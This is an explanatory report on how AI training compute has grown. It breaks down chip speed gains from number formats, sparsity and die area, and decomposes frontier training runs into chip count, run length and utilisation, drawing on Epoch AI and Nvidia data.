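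Most of this gain has already been made. In his 2026 talk, Dally put the overhead on current chips at about 11%, so removing all of it would save only about a tenth of the energy. As with Moore's "cleverness", designers have little waste left to remove.

As matrix units get faster, other parts of the chip also become bottlenecks. Attention, the step in which a language model weighs the relevance of different parts of a text, requires many exponentials as well as matrix multiplications. From the H100 to Blackwell, 8-bit matrix speed rose 2.5x, but the number of exponentials per second rose only from 4.5 trillion to 5 trillion. Nvidia then roughly doubled the exponential rate in Blackwell Ultra without changing the 8-bit matrix speed. A forecast based on peak FLOP/s would not count that change, though it makes attention up to twice as fast.

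### Number formats

Multiplying two numbers in binary works like long multiplication on paper. The circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving the number of digits leaves about a quarter of the work. In Dally's figures for real circuits, a 16-bit floating-point multiplier takes up about a fifth of the area of a 32-bit one and uses 30% of the energy. Addition benefits less, because its work grows only in proportion to the number of digits.

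Halving the bits per number usually only doubles the speed of a complete chip, which is less than the multiplier figures suggest. One likely reason is that the chip also has to move the numbers around, and halving the bits only halves that work.

There are exceptions, because designers choose how much silicon to give each format. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's best chips for 64-bit numbers, which matter in scientific computing but little in AI, peaked with the H100 and has fallen since. Tom's Hardware lists Rubin at 0.25 quadrillion operations per second for 8-bit integers, an eighth of the H100's speed, although Rubin is almost nine times as fast as the H100 for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

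Accuracy limits how few bits each number can use, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which fits the available values to the range of that group. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits. A further 32-bit scale factor for the whole grid adds almost nothing.

Shorter number formats work well for running finished models. Tirumala and Wong report that Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B scored 81.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with both 16-bit and 4-bit numbers. Training is harder because it adds up many tiny corrections, which a short format can round to zero. Some layers are also more sensitive to reduced precision, and developers can keep those in a longer format. If 80% of the operations move to a format that is twice as fast, the whole job takes 60% of the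 original time and runs about 1.7 times as fast.

### Sparsity

Chipmakers can also raise the advertised speed by counting operations that the chip skips. Many of the numbers in a trained model are zero or close to it, and multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result. Since the A100, Nvidia's matrix units have been able to skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Having many zeros is called sparsity, and skipping them doubles the speed in principle.

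The gain from sparsity depends on the data, and to get it, a developer usually has to force half of the model's numbers to zero without making the model worse. Rubin can also use sparsity during attention, where the chip itself reduces the intermediate results to the required pattern. Nvidia lists Rubin's 4-bit speed as 35 petaflop/s dense and 50 sparse, a gain of 1.4x, down from the earlier doubling.

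Comparisons between chips often mix dense and sparse speeds. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported that Rubin has five times Blackwell's performance, but this compares Rubin's sparse 50 petaflop/s with Blackwell's dense 10. The gain is 3.5x if both speeds are dense and 2.5x if both are sparse.

### From the H100 to Blackwell

Nvidia's specifications allow a fairly exact breakdown of the step from the H100 to Blackwell.

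| | H100 | Blackwell | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die area, mm² | 814 | about 1,600 | 2.0x |
| Transistors, billions | 80 | 208 | 2.6x |
| Maximum power, watts | 700 | 1,200 | 1.7x |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 8 | 2.4x |
| Dense speed at 8 bits, petaflop/s | 2 | 5 | 2.5x |
| Dense speed in the shortest format, petaflop/s | 2 (8-bit) | 10 (4-bit) | 5x |

The fastest dense speed rose 5x. Area and the 4-bit format each contributed a factor of 2, and everything else contributed the remaining factor of 1.25. On a log scale, area and format each account for 43% of the gain and everything else for 14%.

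Higher transistor density is enough to explain the rest. Blackwell has about 1.3 times as many transistors per square millimetre, even though SemiAnalysis notes that Nvidia had no real process shrink. Speed per transistor did not improve at a fixed number format, since 2.6 times as many transistors gave 2.5 times the speed.

Tirumala and Wong's figures give a different breakdown of the same 2.5x. Each of Blackwell's processing blocks does twice as many operations per cycle as one of the H100's, and Blackwell also has more blocks and a higher clock rate, which together give the other 1.25x. Both breakdowns are correct, but factors from one can't be multiplied by factors from the other. The extra area holds the larger blocks, so multiplying 2x for area by 2x for larger blocks would count the same improvement twice.

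Rubin's gain over Blackwell owes a lot to a shift towards short number formats. At 8 bits, Rubin is 3.5x faster, which is the product of three factors. The number of processing blocks rose 1.4x, from 160 to 224, Nvidia doubled the operations that each block does per cycle, and the remaining 1.25x probably came from a higher clock rate. At 16 bits the gain was only 1.6x, so the doubling evidently does not extend to that format. A developer who still trains in 16-bit numbers gets less than half of the 8-bit speedup.

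### A thousandfold gain in a decade

In a 2023 talk, Dally presented a chart in which the speed of Nvidia's chips rose 1,000x in about ten years, or 2x a year. This trend is popularly called Huang's Law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Merritt, *Heeding Huang's Law*, an Nvidia blog post about the talk). In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended the chart to Blackwell and reached 5,000x in twelve years. The table shows how he divides the gains, with contribution shares added.

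| Factor | To the H100 | Share | To Blackwell | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16x | 40% | 32x | 41% |
| Complex instructions (mostly matrix units) | 12.5x | 37% | 12.5x | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 13% | 3x | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2x | 10% | 2x | 8% |
| Die area | – | – | 2x | 8% |
| Product | 1,000x | 100% | 4,800x | 100% |

The chart shows the highest rated speed of one chip for running a trained model, using whichever number format is fastest. It rises from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X in 2012, using 32-bit numbers, to 4,000 trillion for the H100, using 8-bit numbers and sparsity. A program could have gained the full 1,000x only if its developers had also switched to shorter numbers and set half of the values in its matrices to zero.

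Del Sozzo and colleagues object to mixing formats this way. They argue that a shorter format can do less and that the number of bits cannot keep falling. They calculate that mixing formats inflates the estimate of progress to nearly double their own. They report sparsity separately because only some programs can use it, and find that it would add about 10 percentage points to yearly growth. The Decoder also attributed much of the speed-up that Nvidia advertised at Blackwell's launch to lower precision. Dally himself said in 2026 that Nvidia had "cheated a little bit" in doubling the die area, because it called two dies one chip.

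Estimates of progress without the format and sparsity gains depend on how one measures the format gain. Dally credits format with 16x up to the H100, based on a fourfold saving in a multiplier each time the number of bits halves. Removing that 16x and his 2x for sparsity leaves 31x in ten years, or 1.41x a year. But a chip's rated speed usually only doubles when the bits halve, so going from 32 to 8 bits would account for 4x. Removing 4x and the same 2x for sparsity leaves 125x, or 1.62x a year. Dally's factors are better evidence of which improvements mattered than of their exact size.

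Dally credits the manufacturing process with only a 3x gain, while transistor density alone gave 8x in the comparison of the V100 with Rubin. The two figures cover different periods, and Dally's measures how much more work a process allows per watt, while the earlier one counts transistors. A chip with eight times as many transistors cannot run them all at full speed unless it gets more power or each operation uses less energy.

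### Measured trends

Most forecasts use the average growth across many chips instead of a single product line. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Hobbhahn and colleagues, found that speed across 47 AI chips had doubled every 2.3 years for a fixed number format, while memory capacity and bandwidth had doubled only every four years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that chip speed grows 1.28x a year for 32-bit numbers (90% interval 1.24x to 1.32x) and 1.38x a year for 16-bit numbers (1.28x to 1.48x).

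Del Sozzo and colleagues report much faster growth at 16 bits, 1.62x a year across all of Nvidia's data-centre chips and 1.69x for the fastest chip of each year. They attribute the difference to two choices. First, they include only the chips that dominate AI work, while broader samples give weight to chips that few people use. Second, they treat ordinary units and matrix units as one series, and use the 32-bit speed for chips from before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware.

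Their series therefore includes the switch from 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary units to 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units. Hobbhahn and colleagues track the two kinds of arithmetic separately and estimate, from limited data, that the switch alone made chips about 10x as fast. Spread over the 18 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues cover, that jump amounts to about 1.14x a year. Dividing 1.62 by this factor gives 1.43x, which lies within the interval for the 16-bit trend. This rough correction suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about where to count the jump.

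The annual growth that a one-time jump in speed appears to add depends on the period over which a forecaster averages it. If a change of number format multiplies speed by J, averaging it over T years gives an apparent growth factor of J^(1/T) per year. A doubling looks like 1.41x a year over two years but 1.07x over ten, so a forecaster can make the trend steeper by choosing a shorter period around the change. Between 2012 and 2024, the shortest format in Nvidia's part of the chart went from 32 bits to 4. If that trend continued for another twelve years, chips would need to calculate with numbers half a bit long. Going down to one bit would allow only two more halvings, which would make chips about 4x faster in total at the usual rate of about 2x per halving.

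The chips in the leading AI supercomputers improved faster than the general trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that speed per chip grew 1.6x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 1.7x. It attributes the faster growth to these systems mostly using leading chips instead of average ones.

Using the fastest chips can explain only part of the gap between 1.38x and 1.6x. If those chips were always three times as fast as the average, their speed would grow at the same rate as the average, so using them raises the growth rate only if their lead is widening. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, that lead grew by about 4% a year, while the gap is 16% a year. Some of the rest may come from systems that replaced chips without matrix units, because their growth would include the whole jump in speed from adding those units. If so, the leading systems can't repeat that gain, and forecasters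 should expect speed per chip to grow more slowly than 1.6x a year unless developers keep moving to shorter number formats.

### When new formats reach training

Developers have not adopted every new format as soon as a chip supported it, but with 16-bit numbers there was little delay. Dally recalls that most researchers were already training with them when Nvidia added support in the mid-2010s. The V100's matrix units followed in 2017. They multiplied 16-bit numbers but could add the results in 32 bits, which protected the small corrections.

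Developers took longer to adopt the 8-bit floating-point format, which Nvidia introduced with the H100 in 2022. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model mainly with 8-bit multiplications, but released it only in December 2024. Nvidia at first emphasised 4-bit formats for running models, but for Rubin it now also lists a 4-bit training speed, alongside speeds for 6, 8 and 16 bits. All four precisions are therefore available for training in 2026, but leading developers rarely publish which ones they use.

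This uncertainty affects the H100-equivalent, because Epoch AI bases the conversion on 8-bit speed. By that measure, a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s and a Rubin chip as almost nine. For a developer who trains in 16-bit numbers, a Blackwell chip still equals 2.5 H100s, but a Rubin chip equals only four.

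## What has made the largest training runs grow?

Faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth in the largest training runs since 2018. The rest came from using more chips per run and training for longer. Epoch AI estimated the growth of each of these three factors and compared their product with the growth of training compute.

### Three factors since 2018

Epoch AI counts a model as a frontier model if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. Training compute for these models grew 5.3x a year between 2010 and May 2024, but growth slowed to about 4.2x a year after 2018. Growth may have slowed because early experiments were small for the hardware of the time, so developers could scale up quickly until runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. The later rate also depends on which models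 are included. Two versions of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, used most of their compute to simulate games, and including them lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3x a year.

To decompose the growth, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each factor over time. The slope of the line gives the yearly growth factor. It then repeated the fits on 500 random samples of the models, a technique known as bootstrapping. A sample could include one model twice and leave out another, so the spread of the results shows how much they depend on which models are in the data. The table gives each factor's median result, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the contribution share calculated from the medians.

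| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Contribution share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |
| Product of the three medians | 3.65x | | |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x | |

The shares change somewhat with the choice of models. The number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth among the five largest models, compared with 40% among the ten largest. If the data start in 2017, speed per chip grows 1.6x a year instead of 1.4x, probably because some of the earliest models in that sample ran on chips without matrix units.

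### The gap between 3.65x and 4.17x

The three medians multiply to less than the growth of training compute. Over five years, the difference compounds to almost a factor of two.

Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. Some developers publish the number of chips but not the length of the run, and others do the opposite, so each of the three trend lines is based on a different group of models. For example, if the longest runs had no published duration, the trend line for training time would be too flat even if every published figure was correct.

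To test this explanation, Epoch AI took only the models for which it had all three numbers, multiplied each model's numbers together, and fitted a line to the products. That line rises 4.27x a year, close to the direct estimate of 4.17x. The 90% bootstrap interval for the difference between the two growth factors runs from -0.4 to 0.7, so the difference is not statistically significant, although a real gap of a few tenths would also fit the data. Some of the agreement is automatic, because Epoch AI calculates training compute from the hardware when a developer doesn't publish enough to count a model's operations.

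None of the three factors includes utilisation. Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models, in which utilisation rose about 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval from 1.0x to 1.2x. As a fourth factor, it would have a contribution share of 7%, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample and the trend were both small. Multiplying 3.65x by 1.1 gives 4.0x, which would explain most of the gap, but multiplying 4.27x by 1.1 gives 4.7x, which overshoots the observed growth. Utilisation growth is therefore too small to infer from what the other factors leave unexplained, so forecasters have to look at how training runs use their chips.

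### Dividing one job among thousands of chips

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters. For each parameter, the developer stores a 16-bit working value, a more precise 32-bit copy, and additional 32-bit values that guide the next update. If there are two of these additional values, as is usual, the total is about 7 terabytes.

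Developers divide the work in several ways at once:

- In data parallelism, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different training examples. They average their corrections once per update, so that all the copies stay the same.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips each hold a part of every matrix. They have to combine their partial results within each layer of the model, many times per update.
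- In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds different layers and passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line. Some chips wait while the line fills and empties. With p stages, and the examples split into m portions, the idle fraction is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1), or 18% for 8 stages and 32 portions.

Beam also uses a fourth method, which is to spread its experts across chips. Experts are the many smaller networks inside a mixture-of-experts model like Beam, which sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Beam has 256 experts and uses 23.4 billion of its parameters at a time.

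As *Agora* (2026) explains, developers choose the combination that best balances the memory each chip needs against the data the chips must exchange. The chips exchange so much data that, without careful design, they spend more time communicating than calculating. Some connections are also much slower than others. Beam's chips sit in racks of 72, and each chip can send about 0.9 terabytes a second within its rack but only 0.05 between racks. Reflection AI therefore kept the frequent exchanges between parts of a layer inside the racks during the main part of training.

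Communication limits how much extra chips speed up training because it doesn't shrink as fast as the calculation does. Suppose an update takes nine seconds of calculation and one second of communication, and the two can't overlap. Doubling the chips halves the calculation to 4.5 seconds but leaves communication at one second, so the update takes 5.5 seconds instead of 10 and the job runs 1.8 times as fast. With ten times the chips, it runs only 5.3 times as fast.

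The same effect appears in real systems, though engineers can run much of the communication at the same time as calculation. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) describes a system for training mixture-of-experts models. When its developers added chips to a fixed-size job training a 352-billion-parameter model, utilisation fell from 32.5% to 27.9%, so each chip did about 14% less useful work. Better software can make up for such losses. The same system trained the model 1.74 to 1.79 times as fast as Megatron-LM, a widely used open-source alternative.

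### Critical batch size

Developers can avoid some of the communication by having each copy of the model process more examples before the copies synchronise. This increases the size of the batch, which is the set of examples used for one update. A larger batch makes the update more accurate, because random differences between examples average out. Beyond the critical batch size, extra examples improve the update so little that they are better used for the next one.

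In the usual simplified model, the number of updates needed to reach a given quality is proportional to

1 + critical batch size / batch size

and the total number of examples processed is proportional to

1 + batch size / critical batch size

If the batch is a tenth of the critical size, doubling it cuts the number of updates by a factor of 1.8. At the critical size, doubling it cuts updates by a factor of only 1.33 and requires 1.5 times as much calculation. A developer could keep adding chips this way and the FLOP count would rise, but a growing share of those FLOP would no longer improve the model.

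The critical size rises as developers train on more data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that it depends mainly on the amount of data rather than the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their fitted formula as

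critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the total number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the batch size is also in tokens. Ten times as much data allows a batch about three times as large.

Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives a critical batch size of about 44 million tokens, though this extends it far beyond the models Zhang and colleagues tested. At that batch size, the run needs about 540,000 updates, one after another. To fit them into the run's 21.9 days, each update can take an average of 3.5 seconds. If the developer used ten times as many chips to finish in a tenth of the time, the chips would have to calculate, exchange and apply each update in 0.35 seconds.

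The limit tightens as runs grow. If compute grows 4.17x a year and a developer divides that growth equally between more parameters and more tokens, the number of tokens doubles each year and the critical batch grows 1.4x. The number of chips has been growing 1.69x a year, so each chip would have about 17% fewer tokens to process per update every year. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) uses a different argument, based on how a model's errors fall with compute, and predicts that the critical batch grows only with the sixth root of training compute, which would be 1.27x a year.

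On either estimate, developers must divide the model more finely to use all the chips, which requires more communication between them. The same paper estimates that moving data will noticeably lower utilisation in runs above about 10^28 FLOP. That is 20 times the largest run in Epoch AI's records, or a little under two years of growth at 5x a year. Developers can delay the problem by training for longer on fewer chips, but run length is also limited.

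### Utilisation in practice

Beam's figures are detailed enough to compare the hardware calculation with a count of operations. Reflection AI used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second. Running at full speed for 21.9 days, they would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The operation count, six times the 23.4 billion active parameters times the 23.8 trillion tokens, is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 13% of the hardware figure.

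Reflection AI reports a utilisation of 21%, but only for periods of steady running. After a restart, the chips typically took 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal speed, and including these slow periods lowers the average to 18%. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into updates that became part of the final model, a fraction engineers call goodput. Failures took up most of the rest, and for 1.7 days the company used the cluster for something else. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 14%, close to the 13% from counting operations. A forecaster who measures duration in calendar days but uses the steady 21% would overestimate training compute by about half.

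The training job was interrupted and had to recover 103 times, or about five times a day, and a typical restart lost about an hour of work. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would have one every 17 minutes and would hardly progress unless it could continue without a full restart. After Reflection AI fixed several faults in its software and monitoring, goodput rose from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the updates, a gain of 1.26x without any new chips. In another case, one routine used so much of each chip that it delayed communication, and replacing it shortened every update by 10%.

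Beam's 21% utilisation is well below the 30% to 50% that large runs have typically reached, and it shows how peak speed can overstate progress. At that rate, a GB300 performs about 0.47 × 10^15 useful operations per second, while an H100 at 40% performs 0.4 × 10^15. The GB300's peak speed is 2.25 times the H100's, but its useful speed here is only 1.2 times as high. The two cases differ in more than the chip, since mixture-of-experts models move more data for each operation, so the comparison is weak evidence about the GB300 itself. Still, it gives forecasters reason to doubt that utilisation will keep rising 1.1x a year.

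### Training across several sites

A training run can use more chips than one data centre holds. Google trained its first Gemini models at several sites, according to *Multicluster training*, a set of notes. Google put a complete copy of the model on each group of 4,096 chips and used data parallelism between the groups, because that method needs the least communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained in more than one data centre.

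OpenAI had to do this because the extra compute "was not available as part of one cluster", according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who is quoted on the page *GPT 4.5*. The distances between the data centres are not public and may be short. OpenAI has also described jobs that occupy several data centres on the same electricity grid.

Longer distances make training harder. Microsoft says that the network between its AI data centres can carry up to 400 terabits a second. Divided among 100,000 chips, that would be 4 gigabits a second each, a hundredth of the bandwidth each of Beam's chips has between racks. *GeoPipe* (2025) warns that slow links between data centres substantially reduce training speed. It proposes a way to reduce the delays, but the method was tested on just 64 chips at three sites. Extra sites therefore allow more chips but reduce utilisation somewhat. Forecasters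 shouldn't treat the size of the largest data centre as a hard limit on training runs, or assume that chips at a second site add their full speed.

### How long a run can usefully last

Training time grew 1.53x a year in the decomposition. Epoch AI later estimated growth of 1.4x a year from 38 language models released since 2020. It puts the limit on training time at about nine months, based on a trade-off between starting early and waiting for better chips and algorithms.

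Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. If the run starts L years before the deadline, the chips work for L years, but they are the chips that were on sale at the start. With price-performance growing at a continuous rate g (the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor), the compute available by the deadline is proportional to

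L × e^(−gL)

Delaying the start of a training run gives it better hardware but leaves less time before a fixed end date. If the run keeps the hardware it starts with, it does the most computation when its length in years, L, equals 1/g, where g is the yearly growth rate of hardware performance per dollar. Sevilla and colleagues estimated g at 0.281, which makes 3.6 years the longest worthwhile run. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, since they let the same chips achieve more, and including them shortened the limit to 1.2 years.

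Epoch AI has since updated both rates, to 1.35x a year for hardware price-performance and 3x a year for algorithms. Their natural logarithms add up to 1.40, so starting a run earlier to make it longer is worthwhile only up to a length of 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. Starting a six-month run a month earlier adds 17% to the working time and lowers efficiency by 11%, which is a net gain. For a twelve-month run, the extra month lowers efficiency by the same 11% but adds only 8% to the working time.

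If training time keeps growing 1.4x a year, it would reach its estimated limit of 8.6 months in May 2027, although that limit could be anywhere from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The limit is soft, so a developer with another reason to train for a year would lose little by doing so. By the same formula, a six-month or twelve-month run delivers 6% less than the best possible result, and an eighteen-month run still delivers 70% of it.

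The result also depends on what the developer can change during the run. If budgets are rising and the developer must buy all the hardware at the start, waiting becomes more attractive and the limit gets shorter. If the developer can add new chips along the way, this added incentive to wait mostly disappears. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case with rising budgets, better algorithms and new chips during the run. Using their original growth rates, they put the limit at 10.2 months.

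Developers do not seem to plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 student project with Epoch AI, tested the model on 95 past runs. The average run used a type of chip that was two and a half years old, giving up about half the available price-performance. New chips come out every year or two, so waiting a month often gains nothing, and owners can use their chips for other work after the run ends. Several developers said they couldn't predict hardware well enough to plan around it.

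The longest run in the data lasted six months, which ruled out only the strictest version of the limit. In a reply, Epoch AI agreed that developers mainly weigh improving the model further against releasing it sooner, but still expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold. Competition between developers probably limits training time more than the formula does, and could do so before or after 2027.

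### Growth without longer runs

If training runs stop getting longer, compute growth falls to the product of the remaining factors. The result depends on which measured rate a forecaster starts from. In the table, the two rates since 2018 are divided by 1.53, and the rate for language models since 2020 is divided by 1.4, to remove the growth in run length.

| Starting rate | Growth per year | Without longer runs | Three years' growth | Without longer runs |
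|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the medians since 2018 | 3.65x | 2.4x | 49x | 14x |
| Training compute since 2018, estimated directly | 4.17x | 2.7x | 73x | 20x |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5x | 3.6x | 125x | 46x |

Developers could make up the difference with more chips. To keep the 3.65x pace, the number of chips in the largest runs would have to grow 2.6x a year instead of 1.69x. That may be possible for a time, because the capacity of the largest data centre has been growing 3.3x a year, counting both more chips and faster ones. If developers gave the largest run a constant share of such a site, training compute could also grow 3.3x a year with no increase in duration, but they choose that share separately for each model.

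### How much of its compute a developer gives to one run

The number of chips in a training run is the number the developer has, multiplied by the share it assigns to that run. Epoch AI's decomposition combines the two, so it doesn't show whether runs use more chips because developers have more or because they assign a larger share to each run.

A company's total computing power can grow without a matching rise in the compute used to train its flagship models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose 17-fold, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Yet GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have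 the really big AI models gone?* notes that on this pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in training methods. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then improve it in post-training, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques then made post-training far more productive.

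In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI had neither the time nor the data to apply the new techniques at the scale of GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller model. Hardware did not cause the decline, since OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was set to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

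Most of a developer's spending on research and development compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public. The final runs of released models took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The estimates are uncertain, especially for MiniMax, where a single video model accounts for about 40% of the training total.

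These are shares of spending. Final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher, because final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments do. If final runs had twice the utilisation of other research, a 10% share of spending would give them 18% of the FLOP.

Developers therefore have room to make their largest run much bigger without buying more chips. If all of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could work on one job at 40% utilisation, it would match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4, the largest run on record, in about eight days. Limits on communication and batch size would prevent this in practice, and about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users. But a company that raised its largest run's share of its total compute from 5% to 20% would quadruple that run's compute. It could not keep doing this indefinitely, because the share, like utilisation, cannot exceed 100%.

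Post-training also makes it harder to estimate training compute from the number of chips and days used. Reflection AI post-trained Beam with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, which took more than twice the chip-days of pretraining. For every chip that updated the model, another four or five ran it to generate attempts at the tasks. Chips usually achieve lower utilisation when running a model than when training it, so applying the pretraining utilisation to all the chip-days would overestimate the compute.

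In September 2025, Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its earlier trend, because post-training would soon make up too much of the total to keep growing so much faster than the rest. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is still the largest known training run. If the largest run had grown 5x a year since then, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but developers of closed models publish too little for Epoch AI to tell whether any run has come close.

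## Do spending and power figures agree with counts of chips?

Developers who keep their training runs secret sometimes disclose how many gigawatts their data centres use, and journalists report what these developers spend on computing. Forecasters can convert either figure into computing power to check estimates based on chip counts.

### Three splits of one total

The peak speed of a cluster equals each of these products:

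number of chips × FLOP/s per chip

hardware cost in dollars × FLOP/s per dollar

power in watts × FLOP/s per watt

Total FLOP/s equals spending multiplied by FLOP/s per dollar (price-performance), and also equals power multiplied by FLOP/s per watt (energy efficiency). Both equations are true by definition, so if the measurements are right, both results will match the total calculated from chip counts.

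Each product already gives the total speed, so a forecaster should use only one of them. Multiplying three estimates of 2.5x growth would give nearly 16x. An easier mistake to make is combining factors from different splits. Suppose spending grows 1.92x a year and each chip gets 1.60x faster. Multiplying these gives 3.07x, which is right only if the price per chip stays the same. If that price also grows 1.20x a year, the number of chips bought grows only 1.60x, and total speed grows 2.56x. After five years, the 3.07x forecast would be about 2.5 times too high.

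### A check on 57 supercomputers

Those rates are close to the real ones in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which has data on all three splits. Its researchers count a system if its AI chips are on one campus and it had at least 1% of the speed of the world's fastest system when it started operating. They ran web searches for every 12-day period from January 2019 to March 2025, used a language model to find possible systems on more than 20,000 web pages, and checked the candidates by hand, which gave them about 500 systems. They fitted growth trends only to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating.

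The dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage varies widely by owner. It includes about 43% of the chips Meta said it had at the end of 2024, under 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips. If the missing systems grew at a different pace from those included, the dataset's trends will be inaccurate.

The table shows yearly growth at 16 bits, with 90% intervals in brackets.

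| Split | Growth in quantity | Growth in speed per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.60x (1.45x to 1.78x) | 1.60x (1.49x to 1.71x) | 2.56x |
| Dollars | 1.92x (1.76x to 2.11x) | 1.36x (1.29x to 1.42x) | 2.61x |
| Watts | 1.95x (1.77x to 2.15x) | 1.34x (1.25x to 1.43x) | 2.61x |
| Speed, estimated directly | | | 2.54x (2.35x to 2.74x) |

The three products differ slightly from the direct estimate but lie well within its interval. Rounding could explain the difference between 2.56x and 2.54x. The larger differences for dollars and watts probably come from missing data, like the gap in the split of training runs. For example, China's Sunway OceanLight has about 108,000 chips but no figure for cost or power, so it can affect only the trends in speed and chips.

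For systems that companies own, total speed grew 2.69x a year, and the three products all come to 2.73x or 2.74x. These systems grew faster because their number of chips grew faster, at 1.82x a year, while speed per chip grew only 1.50x. These rates are a better starting point for forecasts about AI companies than the overall trends, which include government machines, whose speed grew only 1.9x a year.

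### How independent the figures are

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers calculated most of the power and cost figures from the number of chips. For 85% of systems, they multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.03 to include the rest of the computing equipment, and added an allowance for cooling and power conversion. Where an owner had not published a cost, they multiplied the number of chips by the price of one and by about 1.7, to account for servers, networking and a typical discount. If they counted 20% too many chips in such a system, its speed, cost and power would all be 20% too high, and the three products would still agree.

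Systems whose owners published power figures provide a better test. The researchers compared those figures with their own calculations and found a correlation of 0.97. Their calculated values could still all be too high by the same factor, but that wouldn't change the growth rates. The cost estimates are less certain, and the researchers expect a system's true cost to be within a factor of three of their estimate in 90% of cases.

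Nearly all of the gain in energy efficiency came from the chips. The researchers assume that in 2019 an AI data centre drew 1.22 watts for every watt that reached its computers, and 1.10 watts by 2025. That improvement adds less than 2% a year to energy efficiency. Little further improvement is possible, because the ratio cannot fall below 1.

### How much of the growth comes from better technology?

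The share of compute growth that forecasters attribute to better hardware depends on whether they count chips, dollars or watts. Faster chips account for 50% of growth in a count of chips, price-performance accounts for 32% in a count of dollars, and energy efficiency accounts for 30% in a count of watts.

The shares differ because chips became faster partly by costing more and using more power. Hardware cost per chip grew about 1.20x a year and power per chip about 1.22x, based on dividing the growth in cost and power by the growth in the number of chips. A chip with twice as much silicon counts as technical progress in speed per chip, but it may bring no progress in speed per dollar or per watt.

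Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in training compute to higher spending. This is consistent with chip-based breakdowns that attribute a large share of the growth to faster chips, since some of the extra spending paid for those chips.

### Measuring price-performance

To measure price-performance, Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides it by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars:

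sum of (units × speed per chip) / sum of (units × price per chip)

The result is an average weighted by spending, so a chip that accounts for half of the spending gets half of the weight. The average can rise even if no chip improves or gets cheaper, because buyers may shift their spending to better chips.

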